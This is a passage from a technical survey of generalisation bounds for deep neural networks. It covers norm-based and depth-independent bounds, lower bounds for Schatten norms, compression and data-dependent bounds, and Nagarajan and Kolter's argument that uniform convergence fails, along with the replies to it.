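Golowich and colleagues then cover all functions of one variable with a given Lipschitz constant, whether or not a network computes them. For Lipschitz constant 1 and inputs between −R and R, they divide both axes into steps of ε. At each step the rounded function goes up, goes down or stays level, so at most 3^{2R/ε+1} functions are needed. The log covering number grows only as R/ε, and Dudley's integral turns it into a complexity of about R/√n, which does not depend on the original depth L.

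For the Frobenius norm, and without logarithms of n, the resulting bound is

$$\frac{BM}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac rn}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\Gamma)}{r}}\right).$$

The first term is the √L bound for a network of r layers, and the second is the replacement error. Choosing r near √n makes both terms shrink as n^{−1/4}. Together with the earlier bound this gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\lesssim\frac{BM}{\gamma}\,\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\}.$$

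With an n^{−1/4} rate, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples, compared with 4 times for a 1/√n rate. When Golowich and colleagues apply the method to the 2017 covering bound with p = 2, the rate slows to n^{−1/8}, and halving the bound takes 256 times as many. For n = 50,000, the depth-independent term is the smaller of the two only for networks deeper than about 224 layers, even if ln(M/Γ) is no more than 1. Including the omitted logarithm of n raises this threshold to about 8,000 layers.

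The assumption on the norms is also quite restrictive in practice, as Golowich and colleagues note. If M/Γ is 100 in a network of 1,000 layers, the geometric mean of the stable ranks is 1.009, so nearly every matrix has to be close to rank 1. In the running example every matrix has stable rank 10, so M/Γ = 10^{L/2}. The permitted replacement error then exceeds the largest possible output for every choice of r, and the theorem gives no information at any depth. Even with a Frobenius norm of only 2 in every layer, the bound grows as 2^L.

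The argument fails for the spectral norm (p = ∞). In a chain of identity matrices, the product of spectral norms is 1 at any depth, but no matrix is close to rank 1.

### Replacing a matrix by one of higher rank

Golowich and colleagues noted that a weight matrix close to rank k would similarly reduce the later layers to a function of k variables, but they did not pursue the idea. Magen and Shamir applied it to the first layer. If that layer's weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most F, at most F²/ε² of its singular values can exceed ε. Setting the others to zero leaves a matrix of rank at most F²/ε², so the later layers compute a Lipschitz function of at most that many variables.

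Let S be the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. Magen and Shamir's bound is at most ε for inputs of length 1 once

$$n\ge\left(\frac{SF}{\varepsilon}\right)^{cS^2F^2/\varepsilon^2},$$

where c is a constant. This condition involves neither the depth nor the width, and it uses no norm of the later layers except the spectral norm. It also allows activation functions that act on the whole vector at once. But the required number of examples is enormous, because the cover needs a number of functions that grows exponentially with the number of grid points in F²/ε² dimensions. For the running example with ε = 0.1 and c = 1, it is about 10^{1500}.

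Golowich and colleagues even drop the Frobenius norm, treating the whole network as an arbitrary Lipschitz function of its d inputs, and obtain a bound of B∏‖Aᵢ‖/(γn^{1/d}). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and 50,000^{1/3072} is about 1.004, so training on all 50,000 images instead of one reduces the bound by less than half a percent.

### The lower bound for Schatten norms

Consider all networks of depth L and width W in which the Schatten p-norm of Aᵢ is at most Mᵢ, for any p ≥ 1. Golowich and colleagues proved that for some loss with slope at most 1/γ and some inputs of length B, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times

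$$\frac{B\,\prod_{i=1}^L M_i\;W^{\max(0,\;1/2-1/p)}}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The width factor comes from a network whose first matrix is diagonal. Each of the W input coordinates has its own group of n/W training examples, all with B in that coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The activation function outputs the largest coordinate, and the later layers only multiply it by their limits M₂, …, M_L. The network's output on each group therefore depends only on that group's own diagonal entry.

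The n/W random signs in each group add up to about √(n/W) in absolute value. We give a group a positive entry if its sum is positive and a negative one otherwise. A negative entry produces an output of 0, so groups with negative sums contribute 0. Adding up the W groups and dividing by n gives about √(W/n) times the size of an entry.

The Schatten norm limits how large the entries can be. A diagonal matrix with W entries of size t has Schatten p-norm t·W^{1/p}, so a limit of M₁ allows t = M₁·W^{−1/p}. Using W groups multiplies the complexity by √W, and dividing the norm among W entries reduces it by a factor of W^{1/p}, which leaves a factor of W^{1/2−1/p}. This factor is 1 at p = 2, and for p above 2 the complexity grows with width.

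| Norm that the class limits | Width factor, W = 1,000 | Width factor, W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ (spectral) | 32 | 1,000 |
| p = 4 | 5.6 | 32 |
| p = 3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| p = 2 (Frobenius) or below | 1 | 1 |

For p below 2, using many coordinates does not strengthen the lower bound. A network that multiplies one input coordinate by M₁, M₂ and so on already gives the bound, which has no width factor.

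A limit on the spectral norms alone, or on any other Schatten norm with p above 2, therefore cannot give a bound free of width. This is why the covering and PAC-Bayes bounds need a second norm. A limit on the Frobenius norms avoids this problem, and the lower bound in that case is within a factor of a constant times √L of the peeling bound.

The product of norms is also unavoidable in any bound that uses only a norm of each layer, because the class includes a network that multiplies one number by M₁⋯M_L. For Frobenius limits of √10 in ten layers, the lower bound without its constant is 100,000/224 ≈ 450, just under the 540 from Sellke's bound.

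The covering bound of 14 is consistent with this because it applies to a smaller class of networks. A Frobenius limit of √10 allows rank-1 matrices with spectral norm √10, and ten of these in sequence can magnify an input by a factor of 100,000. The covering bound also limits the spectral norms to 1, which excludes such networks.

The figure of 450 also depends on an unbounded loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity never exceeds 1. In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), Vardi, Shamir and Srebro point out that a lower bound on the complexity of the network's raw outputs therefore need not mean that learning with a bounded loss takes more examples.

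### How general the lower bound is

The construction has two further weaknesses. It uses worst-case inputs, and for networks with more than one layer, its activation function takes the maximum over all coordinates, whereas a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

An earlier lower bound by Bartlett and colleagues avoids both weaknesses, since it holds for ReLU networks with at least two units per hidden layer and for any training inputs. For networks whose product of spectral norms is at most s, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times Bs/√n, where n is the number of training inputs and B is their root-mean-square length.

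The proof embeds linear functions in ReLU networks. For any vector a, the first layer computes ReLU(a·x) and ReLU(−a·x), the middle layers pass both numbers unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first to recover a·x. The first and last matrices have spectral norms √2·‖a‖ and √2, and the middle ones have spectral norm 1. So at any depth the class contains every linear function a·x with ‖a‖ ≤ s/2, and the complexity of these functions is known.

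This bound has no width factor, and Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that it does not match the second factor of their spectral complexity, the sum over layers. It confirms the first factor, the product of spectral norms, but does not settle whether width matters for ordinary ReLU networks.

Daniely and Granot (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks*, showed that the number of examples needed to learn two-layer networks with a reference matrix can depend heavily on the activation function. If the function acts on each coordinate separately, this number grows only logarithmically with the width. They also constructed a Lipschitz activation function acting on the whole vector for which it grows in proportion to the width.

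Vardi and colleagues settled the question for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Let s be the limit on the spectral norm of the hidden layer's matrix and b the limit on the length of the output weights. If the inputs have enough coordinates, the class can fit every labelling of a constant times

$$\frac{(b\,s\,B)^2\,W}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, with every output at least ε above or below a reference value. This is a fat-shattering bound, so it also limits learning with a bounded loss. The number of examples needed therefore does grow in proportion to the width when only the spectral norm is under control.

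A ReLU can greatly increase the spectral norm of a matrix. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with random entries of ±1/√1000 has a spectral norm of about 2, because the signs mostly cancel. Taking the absolute value of each entry removes the cancellation and raises the spectral norm to √1000 ≈ 32. Applying a ReLU to each entry instead raises it to about 16, since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2.

If the Frobenius norm is limited to F instead, about (bFB)²/ε² examples are enough for any width, up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues proved this for every Lipschitz activation function that acts on each coordinate separately and maps zero to zero, whereas the peeling proofs for the Frobenius norm need ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). This bound is consistent with the spectral-norm result because F can be as large as s√W.

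Magen and Shamir extended this to any depth, but their bound includes a factor of (ln n)^{3(L−1)/2} in the complexity. For ten layers and n = 50,000, that factor is about 10¹⁴.

For networks with one hidden layer, Lei and Xie proved lower bounds that match their upper bounds up to a constant factor, including for nonzero initial weights. Their measure does not consist of separate layer norms, so the lower bound for such norms does not apply to it.

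### Networks for which the spectral norm is enough

The lower bound for ReLU networks relies on the ReLU's kink at zero and on the freedom to choose any weight matrix. Vardi and colleagues showed that removing either can eliminate the dependence on width.

Suppose the activation function is a power series σ(z) = a₁z + a₂z² + …. Then the Rademacher complexity is at most

$$\frac{b\,\tilde\sigma(sB)}{\sqrt n},\qquad \tilde\sigma(z)=\sum_j|a_j|\,z^j,$$

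for any width. The price depends on how smooth the function is. One smoothed version of the ReLU has a parameter r that controls how sharply it bends at zero. For sB = 1, their upper limit on the factor σ̃ is about 2 at r = 1 and about 2 × 10¹¹ at r = 5. As r grows, the function approaches the ReLU and the guarantee becomes useless.

Convolutional layers restrict the weight matrix to copies of one kernel. The spectral norm of such a matrix is at least the length of the kernel's weight vector, so limiting one limits the other. With a linear output layer and a ReLU, it is enough to have

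$$n\ge 2\,O\left(\frac{b\,s\,B}{\varepsilon}\right)^2,$$

where O is the largest number of positions of the kernel that cover any one input coordinate. A 3 by 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time covers each pixel at most nine times, so O is 9 whether the image has a thousand pixels or a million.

If the network instead takes the maximum over all positions, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the width. Vardi and colleagues proved that this logarithm is unavoidable.

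## Replacing norm products with quantities measured on the data, 2018–2021

The lower bounds in the previous section, which assume the worst possible weights, show that a bound built only from a norm of each layer must contain the product of those norms. From 2018, researchers either avoided the product by measuring how a trained network acts on its training data, or returned to counting weights, which kept the product inside a logarithm.

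### Why the product overstates the effect on real inputs

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has weight matrices A₁ = diag(10, 1) and A₂ = diag(1, 10), and every training input is close to (0, 1). The product of the spectral norms is 100. The first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10, but that coordinate is close to 0, so the hidden vector has length about 1 instead of the 10 that the spectral norm allows. The second layer multiplies the second coordinate by 10, so the output has length about 10.

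Small changes to the input are also magnified at most tenfold, because the first layer magnifies only the first coordinate, which the second layer leaves alone. The 2017 proofs multiply the largest possible norm of the hidden vector (10) by the largest later magnification (10) to get 100. With the measured norm of 1, the product is 10. In a network made of ten such pairs of layers, the product of spectral norms is 10²⁰, but the true magnification is at most 10¹⁰.

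### Compressing a network that damps noise

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) used the fact that trained networks damp random noise. They took a trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and added noise to the input of one layer. The noise had 10% of the norm of that input, and the relative error it caused shrank rapidly in the later layers.

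The running example shows why a matrix can shrink noise without shrinking the input. Each weight matrix acts in only 10 of 1,000 directions. An input that lies in those 10 directions keeps its length, but random noise spreads over all 1,000 and keeps only a hundredth of its squared length. Noise with 10% of the input's length therefore comes out with 1% of the output's length.

The layer cushion measures this effect. It is the largest number μᵢ such that every vector h that reaches layer i from a training example satisfies

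$$\|A_ih\|\ge\mu_i\,\|A_i\|_F\,\|h\| .$$

In the running example, μᵢ is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 if the inputs lie in the ten directions and about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 if they point in random directions. The interlayer cushion, μ_{i→}, applies the same definition to the Jacobians from layer i to the later layers. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's values with respect to an earlier layer's, so it describes how small changes in the earlier layer affect the later one. The theorem caps μ_{i→} at 1/√W.

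To compress a layer, Arora and colleagues draw k random matrices with entries ±1 before seeing the data. They keep only the k inner products of the weight matrix with these random matrices, and rebuild the weights as the average of the random matrices, each multiplied by its inner product. The rebuilding error behaves like random noise, so larger cushions allow a smaller k. Counting the few numbers that remain bounds the compressed network's error rate. Apart from logarithms, this rate exceeds the original network's share of training margins at or below γ by at most a constant times

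$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2L^2\,\max_i\|f(x_i)\|^2}{\gamma^2\,n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}} ,$$

where c is the most by which a ReLU layer shortens a vector on the training data. The theorem also assumes that the network responds almost linearly to the compression noise.

This bound replaces B times the product of spectral norms with the largest output norm on the training data. If the running example's inputs keep their norm through every layer and c is 1, the formula gives 14, the same as the two 2017 bounds, because the product of spectral norms in that example is 1. Doubling every spectral norm would multiply the PAC-Bayes bound by 1,024 regardless of the data, but it raises this bound only to the extent that the outputs grow relative to the margin.

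Arora and colleagues evaluated the bound on a VGG-19 with 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. The closest earlier measure, from the 2017 covering bound, was about 10¹⁵. Their own sum gives each layer an effective number of weights:

| Layer | Actual weights | Effective weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 | 95% |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 | 437% |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 | 586% |
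| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 | 1.9% |

The later layers compress to a few per cent of their size, but layers 4 and 6 have more effective weights than actual weights. These seven layers have 4.2 million effective weights in total. With 50,000 training images, √(4,200,000/50,000) is about 9, so the bound is vacuous even though the figures omit the depth factor, logarithms and constants.

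Like the compression certificates described earlier, the guarantee covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later gave a framework that extends the guarantee to the original network.

### Adding the measurements to the loss

Proving a bound for the original network by uniform convergence requires a class of functions fixed in advance, but the class of all networks with short hidden vectors on the training data depends on that data. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, solved this problem by moving the condition on hidden vectors from the class into the loss.

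Choose a limit κ for each measured quantity, such as the length of a hidden vector. A soft indicator equals 1 while the quantity is at most κ, falls in a straight line to 0 at 2κ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The augmented loss is

$$\tilde\ell=1+(\ell-1)\times(\text{product of all the soft indicators}).$$

If every quantity is within its limit, the product of the indicators is 1 and the augmented loss equals the original loss. If any quantity is at least twice its limit, the augmented loss is 1, as for a wrong answer. For an example with loss 0.2, one hidden vector at 1.5 times its limit and every other quantity within its limit, the product is 0.5 and the augmented loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

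The augmented loss is never below the original, so a bound on it also bounds the error rate on new data. Setting each limit to the largest value observed in training leaves the training loss unchanged. It then remains only to bound the generalisation gap of the augmented loss, and a union bound over possible limits lets them be set after training.

The covering proof requires a bound on how much an error in one layer can change the final loss. Where the network magnifies errors far beyond the limits, the augmented loss is constant at 1, so the error does not change it. The measured magnification can therefore replace the product of spectral norms, provided the indicators do not change too abruptly.

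Wei and Ma's first attempt failed on this last condition because it limited only the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer. By the chain rule, that derivative is a product of Jacobians that depend on the hidden vectors, and nothing limited how fast the product could change. They then limited the Jacobian between every pair of layers. A network with ten weight matrices and nine activation steps counts as 19 layers and needs 190 such limits. When the Jacobians change slightly, the change in their product is a sum of terms, each with one changed factor between two shorter products that the limits already cover.

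The argument requires Jacobians that vary smoothly, so the theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For ReLU networks, Wei and Ma also assume that no unit's input is close to zero, and the bound then contains the inverse of the smallest absolute input over all units and training examples. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had proved a similar PAC-Bayes bound and found that this inverse is large in practice.

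In the simplified theorem, t is the length of the longest input or hidden vector in training and σ is the largest spectral norm of any Jacobian between layers there. Both must be at least 1. If every training margin is at least γ, the error rate is, up to logarithms and a smaller term, at most a constant times

$$\frac{\big(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}+L^3\sigma^2\big)\,t\,\Big(1+\sum_i\|A_i\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+L^2\sigma\Big(1+\sum_i\|A_i\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n},$$

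where the (1,1) norm is the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

The bound grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially, but the powers make its value large. For a smooth version of the running example with σ = t = 1 and entries of equal magnitude, the formula gives about 59,000, compared with 14 from the covering bound. The formula gives the smaller value only if the spectral norms exceed about 2.5 while σ, t and the other norms stay the same. The full theorem keeps each Jacobian separate and is tighter.

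Wei and Ma also compared the leading factors of the two bounds on residual networks of 10 to 28 layers trained on CIFAR-10. Their factor was much smaller than the product of spectral norms and grew slowly with depth. The comparison leaves out the (2,1) norms and the powers of L. The theorem also needs a small modification to cover residual networks.

They then used the theory to design a training penalty on large Jacobians. With it, test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation, and from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate. Each figure comes from a single run, and the standard training recipe still did better, at 4.43%. The lower test error shows that the Jacobians matter for generalisation, but not that the bound is tight.

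Their follow-up, *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019), replaces the many indicators with one number per training example, the all-layer margin. This is the size of the smallest simultaneous perturbation to all layers that makes the network misclassify the example. It is roughly the output margin divided by the sizes of the Jacobians and hidden vectors. The bound depends on the sum of the layers' complexities and on the root-mean-square of the inverse margins, so a few examples with small margins no longer determine it alone.

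### Counting each convolutional filter once

The 2017 covering bound counts a convolutional layer's filter once for every position in the image. Two groups published remedies on the same day in May 2019, each using a different measure of complexity.

Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, counted weights. Let P be the number of weights, with each filter counted once, and let β be the sum over the layers of the spectral norm of the change from the initial weights. If every initial matrix has spectral norm 1, the product of the trained spectral norms is at most (1 + β/L)^L, which is less than e^β. For inputs of length at most 1, moving the weights by a distance ε therefore changes the loss by at most e^β·ε/γ. Covering a ball in P dimensions takes a number of points that grows as the P-th power of the required precision, so

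$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\le P\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{3\beta e^{\beta}}{\gamma\varepsilon}\Big)=P\Big(\beta+\ln\frac{3\beta}{\gamma\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the exponential factor into the sum β. When β is at least 5, the generalisation gap is then at most a constant times √(P(β + ln(1/γ))/n). The image size does not appear in this bound.

Long and Sedghi compared the bounds on a fully connected network whose layers start as the identity and each move by an orthogonal matrix, so that every spectral norm becomes 2. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten layers of width 1,024, n = 50,000 and γ = 1, the new bound is about 46, the covering bound is 150,000 and the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues is 5 × 10¹⁴. Counting weights, √(PL/n), also gives 46, and the new bound is smaller only when the weights move by less than 1 per layer on average.

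In experiments with a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap rose with the number of parameters P times the distance from the initial weights. Adding channels barely changed the gap, because wider networks moved less from their initial weights. The bound still grows at least as √P, and *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023) describes parameter-counting bounds like this one as typically vacuous by several orders of magnitude.

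*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) still uses weight norms. It treats every combination of training image, position and output channel as a separate data point for the same filter. The size of its cover grows only with the logarithm of the number of data points, so repeating a filter adds almost nothing to the bound. The complexity of each layer depends on the (2,1) norm of the change in the filter matrix, and the largest norm of any single patch observed in training replaces the product of the input norm and the earlier layers' spectral norms.

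For a filter applied at 1,024 positions, followed by pooling that leaves 256, these changes remove a factor of 64 from that layer's term. Using the norm of a patch instead of the norm of the whole image removes a further factor of about 11 for 3 by 3 filters, if the activations are spread evenly. The bound still contains the spectral norms of the later layers and the square root of the number of positions after pooling. Ledent and colleagues also adapted loss augmentation to replace these spectral norms with measured values, but the bound then depends on the smallest ReLU input, as Wei and Ma's does.

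When the trained weights are close to the initial weights, the norm-based bound shrinks towards zero apart from its logarithmic and confidence terms, while Long and Sedghi's bound stays at √P or more even if training leaves the weights unchanged. Far from the initial weights, the product of spectral norms introduces an exponential factor into the norm-based bound. Long and Sedghi's bound avoids this factor. Ledent and colleagues argue that no proof of this type can have both advantages, because such a proof requires a choice of which quantities go inside the logarithm.

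### Which tools the later bounds reuse

The 2025 bounds for low-rank networks by Ledent and colleagues use loss augmentation to replace the input length and the spectral norms of earlier layers with the largest measured length of a hidden vector. For convolutional layers, they count each filter once and measure the longest patch. They do not use measured Jacobians, so the spectral norms of the current and later layers still multiply, and the bounds remain vacuous for large networks. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) also adapts to the trained network, through the singular values of its weight matrices, but relies on control of each layer's spectral norm. Compression has had the most numerical success, in certificates such as the 2026 bound for a fine-tuned language model. Arora and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that compressing only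 the change from the initial weights would tighten their bound.

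## The 2019 argument that uniform convergence fails, and the replies

Most attempts to tighten the 2017 bounds kept uniform convergence and changed either the class of networks or the measure of its complexity. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this could not work in general. They found that norm-based bounds can rise as the training set grows, and constructed learning problems in which the trained classifier makes almost no errors, yet every uniform convergence bound of the usual kind is close to 100%.

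### Bounds that rise with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST training sets of increasing size n. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped training once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. With this stopping rule they could set γ = 10 for every n, so only n and the norms could change the bounds. They computed the 2017 covering and PAC-Bayes bounds, with the initial weights as the reference.

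The test error fell as n^−0.43, where n is the training set size. The Euclidean distance between the trained and initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Both bounds have only √n in the denominator, so the growth of the product alone is enough to make them rise, and they grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

A bound that is a thousand times too large can still be informative if it falls at the right rate as the sample size n grows, because dividing it by a thousand gives a good prediction. No constant factor can correct a bound that rises while the test error falls. In this experiment, four times as much data cut the test error by almost half but raised the bounds by a factor of about 2.6. The older bound from counting weights, √(PL/n), does fall with n, as n^−0.5. Replacing the number of weights with norms removed one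 large factor from the bounds but introduced another that grows with n.

The rise depends on how the network is trained, as the fitted rates show.

| Setting | Bounds | Test error | Change in bounds with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batch size 1 | n^0.68 | n^−0.43 | × 2.6 |
| Same, with γ set to the median margin | n^0.48 | – | × 1.9 |
| Width 128 | n^0.94 | – | × 3.7 |
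| Width 2,000 | n^0.79 | – | × 3.0 |
| Batch size 32 | n^−0.23 | n^−0.44 | × 0.73 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.066 | n^−0.35 | × 0.91 |

With batches of 32 or a single hidden layer, the bounds fell, but much more slowly than the test error. The norms also grew with a squared loss, so their growth is not specific to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the size of the weights. With the squared loss, the distance from the initial weights grew as n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as n^0.315.

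All the weight movement that the norms measure counts as complexity, but much of it seems to have little effect on the predictions. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network twice on the same data in different orders, the distance between the two sets of weights grew with n as fast as the distance from the initial weights. Networks trained from the same initial weights on two separate samples also ended far apart, yet every network on the straight line between them had about the same test error.

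### The smallest possible class

A bound for a whole norm ball could be loose just because the ball contains many networks that training never produces. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest class that a uniform convergence bound could use.

Write f_S for the classifier that training returns on the training set S. Choose a collection 𝒮 of training sets that together have probability at least 1 − δ, and keep only the classifiers f_S for S in 𝒮. The tightest uniform convergence bound is then

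$$\varepsilon^{*}=\min_{\mathcal S}\ \max_{S,\,S'\in\mathcal S}\Big|\text{true error of }f_S-\text{error of }f_S\text{ on }S'\Big| .$$

The maximum is over pairs of training sets, so for a classifier learned from S, the error on every S′ in the collection must be close to the true error. The failure probability δ allows us to discard some training sets, but we have to discard the same ones for every classifier.

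Their main example is a linear classifier. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts:

- The signal x₁ is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. It determines the label.
- The noise x₂ has D coordinates, each an independent normal variable with variance 32/D. Its squared length is about 32, and it has no connection with the label.

The classifier computes h(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ and predicts the sign of h. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example to increase y·h(x). The learned weights are therefore w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢx₂⁽ⁱ⁾, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

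On any input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to h(x). On a training input, w₂ also contains that input's own noise vector, which contributes about 32y. The other examples' noise vectors add a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 if D = 1,000n. Up to this random amount,

$$y\,h(x)\approx\begin{cases}4+32=36 & \text{on a training input,}\\ 4 & \text{on a new input,}\\ 4-32=-28 & \text{on a training input with its noise vector negated.}\end{cases}$$

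The classifier is therefore right on every training input and, for D = 1,000n, wrong on only about 0.004% of new ones. But it misclassifies every input in S′, which has the same signals and labels as the training set S but the opposite noise.

A normal distribution is symmetric, so S′ is as likely as S, and each lies outside the collection 𝒮 with probability at most δ. The classifier also has a small chance of having true error above ε and a small chance of getting some of S′ right. These four probabilities sum to less than 4δ, so if δ is at most 1/4, some S avoids all four problems. For that S, the true error is at most ε and the error on S′ is 100%, so ε* is at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires D to exceed constant multiples of both n·ln(n/δ) and n·ln(1/ε).

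The ordinary norm bound for linear functions, MB/(γ√n), also fails here. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The Rademacher complexity bound is therefore about 0.94 for every n, and the uniform convergence theorem doubles it to 1.9. Setting w₂ to zero would give a classifier with few weights and a small bound, but no uniform convergence argument of this kind can extend that bound to the original classifier.

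Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, learning a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions near the training points. The distortions rarely affect new inputs, but they make the class of learned functions complex.

### A ReLU network on two spheres

In their second example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained an ordinary ReLU network, with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, to classify inputs by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres are centred at the origin in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. Training used about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, in batches of 64, with the same stopping rule as before. The test error fell as n^−0.5.

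Nagarajan and Kolter built the altered set by moving each training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label. The result has the same distribution as a real training set, yet the network misclassified all of it, even with 60,000 points. The argument for the linear classifier therefore applies here too, but it rests on measured errors instead of a formula for the learned function. In a third example, an infinitely wide network with exponential activation functions, they derived the learned function exactly.

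Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, explained the failure on the spheres and found a way to remove it. They studied ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width, in which the only bias (a constant added to a layer's output) is in the last layer. Along any ray from the origin, the output of such a network is a straight line:

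$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(0)\qquad\text{for }\alpha>0 .$$

Suppose the network fits the training labels exactly, with +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer. Moving an inner training point to the outer sphere scales it by α = 1.1, so the output becomes 1.1 − 0.1·f(0), which is correctly negative only if f(0) is above 11. Moving an outer point inwards also requires f(0) above 10. When the output bias is small, f(0) is too small, and the network gives the moved point its original label. A large enough bias or training set corrects this. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from this dataset and from the network, which tends to rely on an input's direction instead of its length. Their remedy does not affect the linear example, where the noise causes the failure.

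### Weight decay and one-sided bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their 2019 result does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which would limit the growth of the norms. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, also claims only that uniform convergence fails in some example settings. It then estimates a network's test error without any complexity measure, using how often two separately trained copies disagree on unlabelled data.

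The result also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the absolute difference between true error and training error. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that a performance guarantee needs only one side, the one that rules out classifiers with low training error but high true error. The examples on the spheres and with added noise instead contain a classifier with low true error but high error on one dataset.

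In the linear example the one-sided bound is tiny. Every classifier left in the class has a true error of at most ε, so its true error can exceed its error on any dataset by at most ε. But this argument uses the true error, which a bound is supposed to find. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proof techniques are two-sided and that making them one-sided is not easy. They also show that their lower bound covers PAC-Bayes bounds for a deterministic classifier, even though textbooks usually state PAC-Bayes in one-sided form.

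### Bounding a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that uniform convergence can fail for the learned classifier and applied it to a nearby one. For any surrogate Q, the expected generalisation gap of the learned classifier f is the sum of three expected differences:

$$\underbrace{\text{true}(f)-\text{true}(Q)}_{\text{cost of the swap on new data}}+\underbrace{\text{true}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)}_{\text{gap of the surrogate}}+\underbrace{\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(f)}_{\text{cost of the swap on training data}} ,$$

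where true and train stand for the error on new data and on the training data. Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. A good surrogate depends less on the details of the training set than f does, so it fits the training data slightly worse but comes from a simpler class.

They demonstrate this on a simplified version of the 2019 problem. Inputs are strings of m random bits, labelled by whether ones are in the majority (ignoring ties). The learned classifier is wrong only on the opposites of its n training inputs, the strings with every bit flipped. It has zero training error and a true error of at most n/2^m. The flipped training set is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

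Negrea and colleagues construct the surrogate by discarding the first k bits of every training input and redrawing them at random for each prediction. The surrogate has the same expected true error as the original classifier, but it gets a flipped training input wrong only if it redraws all k bits correctly, which has probability 2^−k. For n = 50,000 and m = 100, their bound on the expected gap of the original classifier is 71% with k = 20, about 2% with k = 25 and less than 0.1% with k = 30, so discarding fewer than a third of the bits is enough to make uniform convergence work.

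They also treat linear regression with noisy labels, where the learned predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly. For any class that contains this predictor with probability above 2/3, the two-sided gap stays above 1.5 times the noise variance. Their surrogate is the shortest vector that fits the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels, and it does satisfy uniform convergence under suitable conditions on the inputs. An early version of this result left out a needed condition, which they have since added.

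Nobody can compute this second surrogate from real data, since that would require knowing the noise. Its purpose is to explain why the predictor generalises. For deep networks, the practical counterpart is the certificate described earlier, which bounds a trained network's error using a substitute and the rate at which the two disagree.

### Counting only functions that fit the data

Taking the supremum only over functions with zero error on the actual training set also avoids the 2019 argument. The classifier learned from S misclassifies every point in S′, so it is excluded when S′ is the training set. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that this version of uniform convergence, combined with a norm constraint, gives the right answer for a linear model.

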